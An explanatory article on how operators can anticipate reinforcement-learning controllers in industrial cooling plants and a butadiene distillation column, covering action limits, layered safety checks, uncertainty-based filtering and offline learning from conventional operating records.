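# Predictability measures in deployed reinforcement-learning control of cooling systems and chemical plants

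## The plants, their controllers and what operators need to predict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns which action suits which situation. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) listed it among methods that have found "some niche applications" in chemical and biological plants.

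A few real plants have nevertheless run on such controllers or similar ones. By 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had put a learned controller in charge of cooling multiple Google data centres. The two companies later worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, to test an agent named BCOOLER on the cooling plants of two commercial sites. Since 2022, a controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control equipment, has operated two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. At each of these sites, an operator still supervised the plant and could take back control, and had to work alongside a controller whose next command nobody had specified in advance.

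### Chiller plants and a butadiene column

A chiller plant makes cold water for a large building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), the paper on BCOOLER, describes a plant with two water loops. The first carries chilled water to coils in the building's air system, which cool and dehumidify the indoor air, and returns the warmed water to the chiller. The chiller uses a refrigeration cycle to move the heat into the second loop, the condenser-water loop, which runs to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. Pumps circulate the water in both loops. Large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly as spares. Some can switch off the compressors in cold weather and use outdoor air to cool the water, which engineers call free cooling.

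Google's data centres use the same sort of equipment, as Evans and Gao (2016) explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Demand for cooling is steadier in these data centres than in a commercial building, where it varies with the number of people inside.

Such a plant is hard to run cheaply. Making the condenser water colder uses more power in the towers but less in the chillers, and the best balance changes with the weather, the load and the number of machines in use. Running an extra machine can reduce power use. In the mild-weather records that Luo and colleagues examined, two chillers drew more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), but less than one when it needed 800. Actions also differ in how long their effects last. Water flow settles at a new value within about five minutes, whereas stopping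 a chiller makes sense only if the remaining ones can meet the building's cooling demand for the next couple of hours.

The Yokkaichi plant uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Heat at the bottom drives vapour up the column while liquid runs down over a stack of trays, so the more volatile substance collects at the top. The substances this column separates boil at nearly the same temperature, which leaves little room for error, and product quality suffers if the liquid level drifts.

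Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, said in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the heat comes from a conventional boiler, which costs money to run, and from other processes' waste heat, which saves money but arrives unevenly. Rain or a sudden drop in air temperature can also upset the column. Operators therefore had two conflicting aims, to keep the level steady and to use as much waste heat as possible, and two valves to control both. They adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article that Yokogawa sponsored. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recalled that operators had to think through how each move would affect the level and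 step in again whenever something disturbed it. They added that one person cannot work both valves at the same time.

### How such plants normally run

Simple feedback loops handle most of the control in both kinds of plant. An engineer, an operator or a higher-level program chooses a target value, called a setpoint, such as a water temperature of 44°F, and the loop adjusts the equipment to reach it. Loops usually use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which measures the gap between the setpoint and the actual value and moves a valve or motor according to how large the gap is now, how much it has added up over time and how fast it is changing.

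In a cooling plant, a rule-based controller, which Luo and colleagues call the Sequence of Operations, sits above these loops. It starts and stops equipment and gives the loops their setpoints, following rules that engineers wrote from experience and basic physics. The rules are coarse. At one site they held the condenser-water setpoint at a single value, whereas BCOOLER varied it. But they are deterministic, so the same conditions always produce the same command. An operator who knows the rules can use the weather forecast to work out what the plant will do that afternoon, and any learned controller that replaces them has to meet the same standard of predictability.

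A chemical plant has a distributed control system (DCS), which runs its control loops and lets operators monitor the process. The DCS also has alarms, and interlocks that block an action unless certain conditions hold. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the PID loops in real time. A common form is model predictive control, which computes the best series of moves over a limited period, carries out the first, and then recomputes the series using new measurements.

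Hiroshi Tanoguchi, another Yokogawa vice president, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that many customers put the share of control points that run without manual help at around 50 to 70%, though he had no survey to back the figure. Yokogawa (2022) said APC copes poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes to machinery. Yokogawa was selling an alternative at the time, but its criticism has some independent support for this column, because the plant's own staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves with the DCS and APC.

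The learned controllers worked at different layers of the control system. BCOOLER issued setpoints and switched equipment on and off, and left the rest to the existing control loops. The Yokkaichi controller directly sets the manipulated variable, in this case the valve setting. This is probably harder for an operator to interpret, because a new temperature setpoint shows where the water temperature is heading, whereas predicting the liquid level that will follow from a new valve setting requires knowing the column well.

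### State, action, reward and policy

Four terms describe a reinforcement-learning problem, and BCOOLER gives a concrete instance of each. The state is what the controller knows about the plant: 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on, refreshed every five minutes. An action is one complete set of commands, in this case 12 values that included chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of towers in use. The reward is the score. BCOOLER's was the energy that the chiller plant had used in the five-minute step, with a minus sign in front, so that less energy meant a better score. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, and learning means finding the policy with the greatest expected total reward,

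$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step that counts, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues also required the policy to respect limits on commands and on measured temperatures, flows and the like.

A policy of this kind need not exist as a list of rules. BCOOLER relied on an action-value function, $Q(s,a)$, which predicts how well things will go if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its existing policy. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value gives a better policy. That policy generates new data, the data improve the prediction, and the cycle repeats. At each step, BCOOLER used neural networks to evaluate up to 100,000 candidate actions, looking 15 minutes ahead, and usually sent the one with the best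 prediction among those it had not ruled out. An operator cannot do that search mentally or look up the answer.

The projects differed most in where their training data came from. BCOOLER had no accurate simulator of the plant. It had less than a year of records from the rule-based controller, and these were poor training data because that controller was so regular. Many of its commands never changed, so the networks could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load while ignoring the commands, which made them useless for choosing among commands. Data from BCOOLER's own control were far richer, but they accumulated at only around 300 examples a day.

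Yokogawa instead trained its controller on a simulated version of the column, using Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Hasegawa said the training took about 30 trials. Mistakes made in a simulator can't harm the plant, but the simulator's own errors carry over into the policy, so the team compared the result with past operating data and live data before letting the controller operate the valves. In the companies' announcement of the controller's adoption (Yokogawa, 2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara institute argued that the reward function is the key to the method, because building process-control knowledge into it makes the resulting model reliable.

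DeepMind also explored simulation. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of a large cooling plant for reinforcement-learning research and compares it with data from a real plant. For BCOOLER, however, transfer from simulated plants to real ones was still future work.

### Safe commands that surprise people

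Predictability here means how well an operator can anticipate the range, size and timing of a controller's next moves, and the state in which it will leave the plant. An operator at the Yokkaichi column would want to know how far the valves might travel, how big the next move is likely to be and when it will come. The operator would also want to know what the level and heat supply would be if the controller stopped immediately and a person had to take over.

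Predictability is separate from safety. A valve that opened fully at noon every day would be perfectly predictable but could still ruin a batch. The opposite case, a controller that runs safely but surprises its operators, is more interesting for learned control, and it happened at Yokkaichi. During the first long trial, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. The team member recalled in Yokogawa's customer story that they were nervous because the controller "could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". The trial ran to its end without a manual takeover or any off-spec product. This is one person's recollection, and it does not include the number of calls or which of the controller's moves prompted them. Still, Yokogawa, as the vendor, has little reason to invent a story about customers who wanted to switch its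 product off.

In another example, BCOOLER controlled a site where the water supplied to the building was not supposed to exceed 45°F. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe, so a chiller setpoint of 45°F delivered water at 43°F by the supply sensor. BCOOLER detected the discrepancy in its data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply to 45°F. The command saved energy and kept the water within the limit, but it would have looked like a violation to an operator who did not know about the discrepancy.

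Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, likewise reported, as praise, that Google's controller had found ways of managing cooling that "surprised even the data centre operators". One operator was delighted to see the system use winter weather to make colder water than usual. Such surprises can teach operators something, as the Yokkaichi staff said of their valves, but they are less welcome when an operator has to decide whether an odd command is a clever saving or a fault.

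The builders seldom gave predictability as the reason for their precautions. Gamble and Gao cited safety and reliability. Luo and colleagues limited how often chillers could start and stop to prevent excessive cycling, and they reduced the number of candidate actions because the computer had to finish its search within a minute. But the BCOOLER team chose a fixed look-ahead period over a discount factor partly because facility managers found it easier to understand, and Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the Yokkaichi plant's owner, said that a long review of the controller's suggestions had helped operators "understand and trust the model". For most of the other measures, any claim about predictability is inferred from how the measure works. The inference is often sound. For example, operators can be sure that a setpoint restricted to a certain band will stay within it. But none of the companies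 has reported testing how often operators correctly predict the controller's next move.

### Who controlled what, and when

Google's engineers began applying machine learning to data-centre cooling around 2014, and DeepMind joined them later. By July 2016 they had a system that recommended actions, which people vetted and carried out. It used several groups of neural networks, trained on past sensor readings, to predict the site's energy efficiency and its temperature and pressure over the next hour. In August 2018 Gamble and Gao announced a switch to direct control, which Google made partly because operators found the manual version too laborious. Every five minutes the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors, chose actions in the cloud and sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out. Operators supervised the system and could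 exit AI control at any time. The controller had been in place for some months by the time of the announcement. Gamble and Gao wrote that it ran in "multiple" data centres but gave no number.

The BCOOLER tests were smaller, and Luo and colleagues documented them much more fully. One site was a university, where the chiller plant cooled several campus buildings. The other combined a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each test lasted about three months, in the season between warmer and cooler weather; the plotted results for one of them run from 19 July to 1 November 2021. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller so that the two would face similar conditions, which meant that staff dealt with both controllers in the same week. The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator of the building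 management system flipped a switch. Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER's outputs "recommendations", but once the switch was on, BCOOLER controlled the plant directly, with nobody approving its outputs one by one.

The joint project at Yokkaichi began in August 2020, when the chemical company JSR owned the plant. Operators entered the controller's suggestions by hand for months before it controlled the valves directly. It then ran the two valves continuously for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. JSR sold its elastomers business soon afterwards, and the unit became ENEOS Materials on 1 April 2022, which is why the same column appears under two owners' names. Operation resumed that April, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had spent more than four years in routine production,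 according to Sakura.

Yokogawa's accounts of the restart do not quite agree. The 2023 announcement emphasises that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, while the customer story says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. The two may refer to different changes. The discrepancy matters to operators because they may have to learn how a new version behaves.

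The companies reported savings at all of these sites, from 9% of the chiller plant's energy at one BCOOLER site to about 40% of the steam at Yokkaichi.

### Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning

Google's 2016 and 2018 announcements about its data centres both describe neural networks that predict the effects of possible actions. The 2018 system also searches for the actions that use the least energy within the safety constraints. Writers often cite these data centres as the leading example of reinforcement learning in industry, but neither announcement contains the term, and the public evidence for the label is limited.

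The best evidence that Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning comes from Luo and colleagues, who say BCOOLER is based on that earlier work and call its core algorithm "similar" to the one used in the data centres. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) accepts BCOOLER as a field case but excludes the data-centre system unless a public primary source establishes that its controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

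Reinforcement learning and predictive control with a learned model are hard to tell apart from outside. BCOOLER looks much like predictive control, with its 15-minute horizon and its separate predictions for energy and for each limited quantity. It counts as reinforcement learning because it learns from the results of its own control decisions. The team retrained the networks every day on data up to the day before, and the improved predictions gave the next day's policy. Gamble and Gao reported that Google's controller got better as data accumulated, which would fit either description.

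Researchers do not use the terms "reinforcement learning" and "model-predictive control" consistently. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) presented another Google controller, one for temperature and airflow on a server floor, as reinforcement learning "in the wild", despite the paper's title. The more recent *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) treats the two methods as separate families and classes Google's predictive controller as model-predictive control.

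Rawat's standard is strict but fair, since the case for calling the 2018 system reinforcement learning rests on the word "similar" in a later paper. But that paper came from DeepMind and Google, whose staff were in a position to know, so the system was probably reinforcement learning in whatever sense BCOOLER was. The case is weaker for the 2016 recommendation system, because Evans and Gao describe only networks that learned from historical data to make predictions. "Learned controller" is accurate for the 2018 system either way. The label makes little difference to the operator in the control room, because the commands still came from a search through a neural network's predictions and were not listed in a rulebook beforehand.

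## Limits on what the controller may command

The most direct way to make a learned controller easier to anticipate is to set limits in advance on the commands it may issue, such as a lowest and a highest chiller temperature. Software can check these action limits before a command goes out, because the check needs only the command and perhaps a few current readings. Outcome constraints, which limit what happens in the plant afterwards, are harder to enforce because the controller has to predict the effect of its command. Luo and colleagues therefore required their controller, BCOOLER, to obey its 59 action limits without exception but allowed small violations of its 24 outcome constraints.

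### Twelve commands and 59 inequalities

Each BCOOLER action consisted of 12 values. For one of the two sites, Luo and colleagues list what each value could be:

| Command | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Temperature of chillers 1, 2 and 3 (one setpoint each) | 40 to 52°F |
| Number of chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52°F |
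| Number of cooling towers | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling-tower temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Condenser-water flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of condenser-water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Pressure difference that drives the chilled water | 12.5 to 20 pounds per square inch |
| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1 to 3 |

The allowed range was only 12 degrees wide for the chiller setpoints, but 60 for the cooling-tower setpoint. The minimum of one tower and one pump per loop prevented BCOOLER from commanding all the pumps to stop.

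The team also excluded the order in which the chillers start and stop from the tests, so operators could be certain that BCOOLER would not change it. The team had considered letting the agent choose this order, but it can change only every few weeks and has to spread the running hours fairly among the machines. Hand-written rules, not the neural networks, decided how many chillers to run.

BCOOLER always produced a full set of 12 values, but the plant did not use the free-cooling values when the compressors were running or the compressor values during free cooling. An operator therefore had to know which mode the plant was in to interpret a command.

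The ranges were only part of the 59 limits. Twelve ranges need only 24 bounds, so more than half of the limits probably did something else, such as tying one command to another. The team wrote each limit as an inequality in a configuration file for the site, and an inequality could contain commands, measurements or both. Luo and colleagues give the example $a_1 \le 42$, where $a_1$ is the temperature setpoint of one chiller. Other limits depended on values the facility manager had picked. Luo and colleagues did not publish the full list, or the ranges for the second site.

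A small invented example shows how two limits can interact. Suppose that each condenser-water pump may carry at most 1,800 gallons per minute and that each running tower needs at least 1,500. If $p$ is the number of pumps, $t$ the number of towers and $F$ the total flow, the two limits are

$$F \le 1{,}800\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \ge 1{,}500\,t.$$

Under these limits, one pump can serve only one tower, because two towers would need 3,000 gallons per minute. The limits allow six of the nine combinations of one to three pumps with one to three towers, although neither limit covers pumps and towers together.

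BCOOLER shortened its search by building candidate actions one value at a time and applying the relevant limits before adding the next value. With the two limits above, after picking one pump, it would drop every candidate with two or three towers before combining them with chiller temperatures.

The limits greatly reduce the search because each setting multiplies the number of combinations. Luo and colleagues put the number without limits on the order of 10 million, even with just four trial values for each continuous setting. That figure follows from the table, where the seven continuous settings give $4^7 = 16{,}384$ combinations and the five equipment counts give $4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 432$, for a total of about 7 million. With the limits in place, the search typically produced around 100,000 candidates, or roughly one in a hundred. If more remained, BCOOLER discarded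 some at random to bring the number back to about 100,000.

The limits also influenced the choice of algorithm. Many reinforcement-learning controllers use a policy network, a neural network that outputs an action directly. The BCOOLER team chose a search instead, partly because it is difficult to train a policy network to satisfy so many limits at once. A search can exclude any candidate action that violates a limit.

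### What an operator can rule out

An operator who knows the limits knows which commands are possible. In the pump example, if two pumps and two towers are running, the flow setpoint must lie between 3,000 and 3,600 gallons per minute. If the screen shows 4,500, the operator knows that either the software has failed or someone has changed the limits, and doesn't have to consider whether the controller has learned a better strategy.

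A command inside the limits is much harder to judge. For example, BCOOLER offset a sensor error with a 47°F setpoint. That setpoint would fall well within the published range of 40 to 52°F, so the range would not have helped an operator understand the command.

How much a limit narrows the controller's choices also depends on the state of the plant. With three pumps and one tower, the same two inequalities allow any flow from 1,500 to 5,400 gallons per minute, which is most of the published range.

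Knowing the limits is also not enough to predict the next command. At a typical step, BCOOLER still had about 100,000 permitted candidates. A rule-based controller under the same limits would still be easy to predict, but BCOOLER might have issued different commands even under identical conditions, because its search drew trial values for the continuous settings at random and sometimes discarded candidates at random.

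An operator can keep 12 ranges in mind, but probably not 59 inequalities that interact and partly depend on current readings. A screen showing the current allowed range for each command would solve much of this problem, but Luo and colleagues do not mention one.

### Checking a command twice

In Google's data centres, two systems checked each command. According to Gamble and Gao, the cloud system first checked its chosen actions against safety constraints that the data-centre operators had defined. It then sent the actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. Gamble and Gao called this two-layer verification and listed it as one of eight safety mechanisms.

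The second check can catch a software fault or a transmission error even if the two lists are the same, and if they differ, it can also catch whatever the first list leaves out. The local check is probably more useful to an operator because it works without the cloud system. The neural networks may behave differently as they learn from new data, but the local bounds stay the same until someone changes them, and Gamble and Gao wrote that operators kept full control of them.

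At the BCOOLER sites, the building management system provided a second check by running its own safety checks on each action, which it could modify before passing it to the equipment. This protects the plant but can make the controller harder to follow, because the equipment might receive a different command from the one BCOOLER issued. The software that translated BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands also changed several times during the live tests. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the local checks altered an action, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often Google's local systems rejected one.

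For safety and reliability, Google also restricted its controller to a narrower operating regime than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that this sacrificed some energy savings. Narrower boundaries leave fewer possible commands, so the restriction probably also made the controller easier to predict.

It did not prevent surprises, however, since the unusually cold winter water presumably came from commands inside the boundaries.

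Gamble and Gao also planned to expand the narrow regime's boundaries as the technology matured, to save more energy. Each expansion would allow some commands that operators had never seen the controller give, so part of what they had learned about its behavior would no longer hold. Gamble and Gao did not publish figures for the 2018 or planned boundaries, or the constraints on either list.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

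The Yokkaichi controller commanded only two valves, so an operator could easily remember a range for each. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that rule-based limits constrained the controller and that the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, Control Global reported.

The operators were familiar with the interlocks before the project, and Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa told Hydrocarbon Processing that keeping them had helped to reassure the staff. The limits apply to every command the controller issues, but an interlock acts only when a particular condition is not met, so an operator can't use it to anticipate ordinary valve moves.

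Japanese government documents give more detail on where the valve limits came from. Three bodies responsible for plant safety (the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare) run the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. Its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) set out a method for assessing a system that contains machine learning. A company first states what the whole system must achieve ("quality in use"). From this it derives what the learned component must do ("external quality"), keeping the requirements for avoiding risk separate from those for performance.

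The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) includes the project that Yokogawa and JSR, the plant's owner at the time, were running at Yokkaichi. The entry's first requirement for the whole system is that it must not create operating conditions beyond the equipment's allowable safety specifications. The learned component's output must correspondingly stay within a range based on those specifications, an action limit that software can check exactly. The other risk requirement, that output be stable under various conditions, is vaguer. The companies translated it into keeping the accuracy of the predicted operating parameters above "a certain level".

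When the council published the summary in March 2021, the controller was still only making suggestions. Sakura's rule-based limits may be the same range carried over into direct control, but neither Control Global nor the council makes that connection.

The same document describes a system from the oil refiner ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks whose output went directly to the plant. It too had to keep its output within a safe range, but it also had to indicate when the plant had moved outside the conditions it was trained on. This warning would help operators because the controller's commands may be least familiar to them when it has had the least relevant training. The JSR entry contains no requirement for such a warning.

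The council's involvement was not an independent inspection. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* describes the examples as based on actual assessments under the guidelines, but Tanoguchi said that companies refer to the guidelines and carry out their own evaluations. According to Yokogawa, its manager who proposed the trial and the JSR manager he approached had worked together on the committee that drew up the guidelines. The record is therefore good evidence that the companies made the output range a formal requirement, but weaker evidence that the limit worked as intended.

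The council's summary has no figures for the range, but the council published the full record separately. Neither the companies' announcement of the 35-day trial nor Control Global's article includes limits on how far either valve could open or close.

The plant's staff gave one figure, for the liquid level, which the controller kept within about 5% of its target. This figure describes the result of the controller's commands, so operators can use it to judge whether the controller is doing its job but can't work out from it where a valve will go next. The equipment's safe range limits the valves but doesn't guarantee a good product, because a valve setting can be harmless to the column and still push the butadiene off specification.

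### When the limits were too tight

Writing good limits for the controller turned out to be hard at the BCOOLER sites. Facility managers could look at a plant and see whether something was out of bounds, but no one had asked them before to list every bound in advance as a set of inequalities. They drew up the list with DeepMind and Trane before the live tests began, and parts of it were wrong.

One problem was that limits could conflict. In the pump example, suppose the facility manager adds a rule that at least two towers must run in hot weather. This causes no trouble on most days. But on a hot day when two of the three pumps are out for repair, the remaining pump can carry only 1,800 gallons per minute and the two towers need 3,000, so no command is permitted. Each of the three rules is reasonable by itself, so someone checking them one at a time would approve them all.

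Luo and colleagues report that the search sometimes ended with no candidates, which returned control to the rule-based controller, but they do not say which limits conflicted. Limits meant to make the controller easier for operators to anticipate could thus cause a sudden handover that nobody had foreseen.

The problem was visible because the searches returned no candidates. The engineers looked at how each round of filtering had reduced the candidates, identified the limits that conflicted, and worked out a correction with Trane. They also had to ask the facility managers which limits were necessary.

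A limit that is merely too strict is harder to notice, because the controller keeps running but makes worse choices. The team regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller to check that BCOOLER was working properly, and these comparisons revealed some of the overly strict limits. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it. The team and Trane then relaxed those limits.

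A sensible way to test a limit is to compare it with the commands the conventional controller has given. If staff have long accepted a command from that controller, there is good reason to doubt a limit that forbids the learned controller to give the same one. The limit may still be right, since the conventional controller may have been doing something unwise.

The test can reveal only limits that are stricter than existing practice, so it can't find limits that are too loose. It can also miss limits that are too strict. If a limit had ruled out condenser water colder than the rule-based controller ever made, the test would not have exposed it, because that controller never gave such a command, and BCOOLER would have lost one of the ways it saved energy.

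When the team checked the plant data, it also found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraint definitions. An inequality can look correct and still compare, for example, a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit bound.

Luo and colleagues describe the repairs as time-consuming but necessary. They do not say how many limits they relaxed, by how much, or how much extra energy the stricter versions had required. They also do not say whether anyone told the operators on shift about the changes. An operator who knew only the original limits could have mistaken a newly permitted command for a fault.

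Much of this work must be redone at each new site, because the configuration file depends on the site's equipment and its managers' preferences. The team suggested that future work could find a better way to translate what customers want into terms the agent can use, and could use human feedback more directly to teach the agent how to behave at a particular site.

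## Excluding actions whose effects are uncertain

To satisfy an outcome constraint, a controller has to predict the effects of its commands, and those predictions may be wrong. Some builders therefore made their controllers estimate how uncertain each prediction was and avoid the commands with the most uncertain effects.

The problem is common in learned control of physical systems. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that a controller can satisfy its constraints in theory and still violate them in a real system, partly because the model used for training differs from the real system.

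### Ten networks and a margin

BCOOLER made its predictions with an ensemble of ten neural networks. Luo and colleagues gave all ten the same structure and training data, but started each with different random weights and fed it the data in a different order. Such networks tend to make similar predictions when the data show clearly what a command does, but their predictions spread out when the data are sparse because the random differences then matter more. BCOOLER used the standard deviation of the ten predictions as its measure of uncertainty.

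Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that obeyed the action limits. It fed each candidate's 12 commands to the networks, along with the 50 current measurements. Each network returned 25 predictions for the next 15 minutes, one for the plant's average power use and one for each of the 24 outcome constraints. A single decision could require 25 million predictions across all the networks. Because an average could hide a brief violation, the networks predicted the highest reading during the 15 minutes if a constraint set an upper bound, and the lowest if it set a lower bound.

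BCOOLER then discarded every candidate that came too close to a bound. For an upper bound $u$, a candidate survived only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F. For one candidate action, five networks predict a peak of 43.7°F and the other five predict 44.7°F. Adding the standard deviation of 0.5 to the mean of 44.2 gives 44.7, so the candidate passes. For another candidate, five networks predict 44.2°F and five predict 45.2°F. The mean of 44.7 is below the limit, but adding the standard deviation of 0.5 gives 45.2, so BCOOLER discards the candidate. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same mean would have passed.

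The rule keeps the plant a little short of its limits, which is useful to an operator who may have to take over. But the size of the gap depends on how much the networks disagree, which an operator can't see. As BCOOLER collected data and retrained each day, its networks probably came to agree more about common conditions, so it could run the plant closer to a limit than it had in the same weather a month earlier.

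Some of the limits also moved. Luo and colleagues give a formula for one upper limit on a temperature, which combined measurements with values that the facility manager chose. They do not interpret it, but it looks like a sliding scale. Suppose the target for the water falls steadily from 48°F to 42°F as the outdoor temperature rises from 50°F to 80°F, and stays level outside that range. The water may be up to 3 degrees warmer than the target, but never warmer than 50°F. If $g$ is the target, the limit is

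$$\min(50,\; g+3).$$

At 65°F outdoors, the target is 45°F and the limit is 48°F. At 80°F outdoors, the limit drops to 45°F. An operator who remembered only one limit would misjudge how close BCOOLER was to it at other outdoor temperatures.

The team could instead have subtracted a penalty for each violation from the controller's score, but it found specific penalty values very hard to get. A filter is also easier for an operator to reason about. A large enough energy saving could outweigh a penalty, whereas with the filter BCOOLER never chose an action that it predicted would break a limit.

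If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, an action that only just passed the filter would still break the limit about one time in six. That figure may be too low, because $\sigma$ measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ and can't reveal a mistake they all share. For example, in early versions of the model, the commands had little effect on the predictions. Ten networks with that flaw could have made nearly identical predictions about the effect of a command, all of them wrong. To find the flaw, the team needed separate tests in which it changed one command at a time and compared the change in the prediction with what engineers expected.

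The 15-minute horizon was another weakness, because the filter could not catch a violation that took an hour to develop. That was one reason for leaving the number of running chillers to hand-written rules.

### Preferring familiar actions

BCOOLER normally chose the surviving candidate with the highest value of

$$-\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E,$$

where $\mu_E$ is the mean prediction for power use and $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the networks predict 300 kilowatts for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 5, and 290 kilowatts for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 20. BCOOLER would treat A as if it used 305 kilowatts and B as if it used 310, and would choose A. It would give up an expected saving of 10 kilowatts in return for a more certain result.

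This penalty tends to keep a controller near actions in its training data, because the networks' predictions usually differ less for situations that are common in that data. Luo and colleagues compare it to other methods that penalize actions rarely seen in training. However, a large predicted saving can outweigh the penalty, and a setpoint that is common in the data for mild weather may be rare in the data for the hottest day of the year.

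If the data come from the rule-based controller, a preference for familiar actions should also suit the operators, who have watched that controller for years. BCOOLER started with such records, but they were too regular for it to learn enough from them. Even after the team cut the model's measurements from 176 to the 50 most useful, the networks could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, which mattered because these pumps consume a lot of power. The team therefore trained only on data from BCOOLER's own control, although it had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller.

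After that change, the penalty was lower for actions BCOOLER had taken before, which were not necessarily the ones operators were used to. For example, BCOOLER on average chose lower condenser-water setpoints than the rule-based controller's fixed value. If BCOOLER had seldom used that value, its networks' predictions might have differed about the effect of the setpoint operators knew best, while the colder setpoints would have carried little penalty.

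Operators could still have learned what BCOOLER usually did, and the penalty probably helped by making its behavior more consistent. But they had only three months, and BCOOLER ran the plant only on alternate days. Luo and colleagues did not test BCOOLER without the penalty, because the weather and equipment changed too much during the trials for a fair comparison. The penalty's effects on energy use and the regularity of the commands are therefore unknown.

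### A controller trained on conventional operation

A controller that learns only from records of a conventional controller should be more familiar to operators. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested such a controller in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Live tests are valuable because, as *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concluded, deployments have lagged behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

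Each room had 10 or 11 units that cooled the air with chilled water. The controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes. In offline reinforcement learning, the controller learns from existing records without trying out actions on the plant during training. Zhan and colleagues had about 20 months of records for one room and 15 for the other, produced by the conventional controllers already in use.

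During training, they compared the policy's choice $\pi(s)$ in a recorded state $s$ with the action $a$ in the record. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the policy with the highest average value of

$$\lambda_\alpha\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell(s,\pi(s)).$$

The first term rewards actions with a high predicted value. The second penalises the policy for departing from the record, and the penalty grows with the square of the departure. Zhan and colleagues scaled fan speeds and valve openings to run from 0 to 1, so if the record shows a fan at 60%, the penalty is 0.01 for choosing 70% and 0.04 for choosing 80%.

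The last term, $\ell$, comes from physics. The team trained one model to predict how the room would change forward in time and another to predict the same change in reverse. The two predictions should cancel out, and $\ell$ measures how far they are from doing so. Zhan and colleagues added this term because controllers that only stay close to their records are often too conservative and perform poorly in new conditions.

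The weight $\lambda_\alpha$ equals a chosen number $\alpha$ divided by the average size of the predicted values. A larger $\alpha$ lets this controller depart further from recorded operation, whereas in BCOOLER a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. Zhan and colleagues tried values from 2.5 to 10 and observed that a moderate increase saved more energy. Staying closer to recorded operation therefore reduced the savings, but they did not publish the savings at each setting.

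The live tests ran for more than 2,000 hours in total during 2024. The data centre's operator first let the team control four cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. The units used 14 to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under their usual PID control, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded the 25°C limit. The comparison used selected periods with similar server loads. Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research, employed some of the authors.

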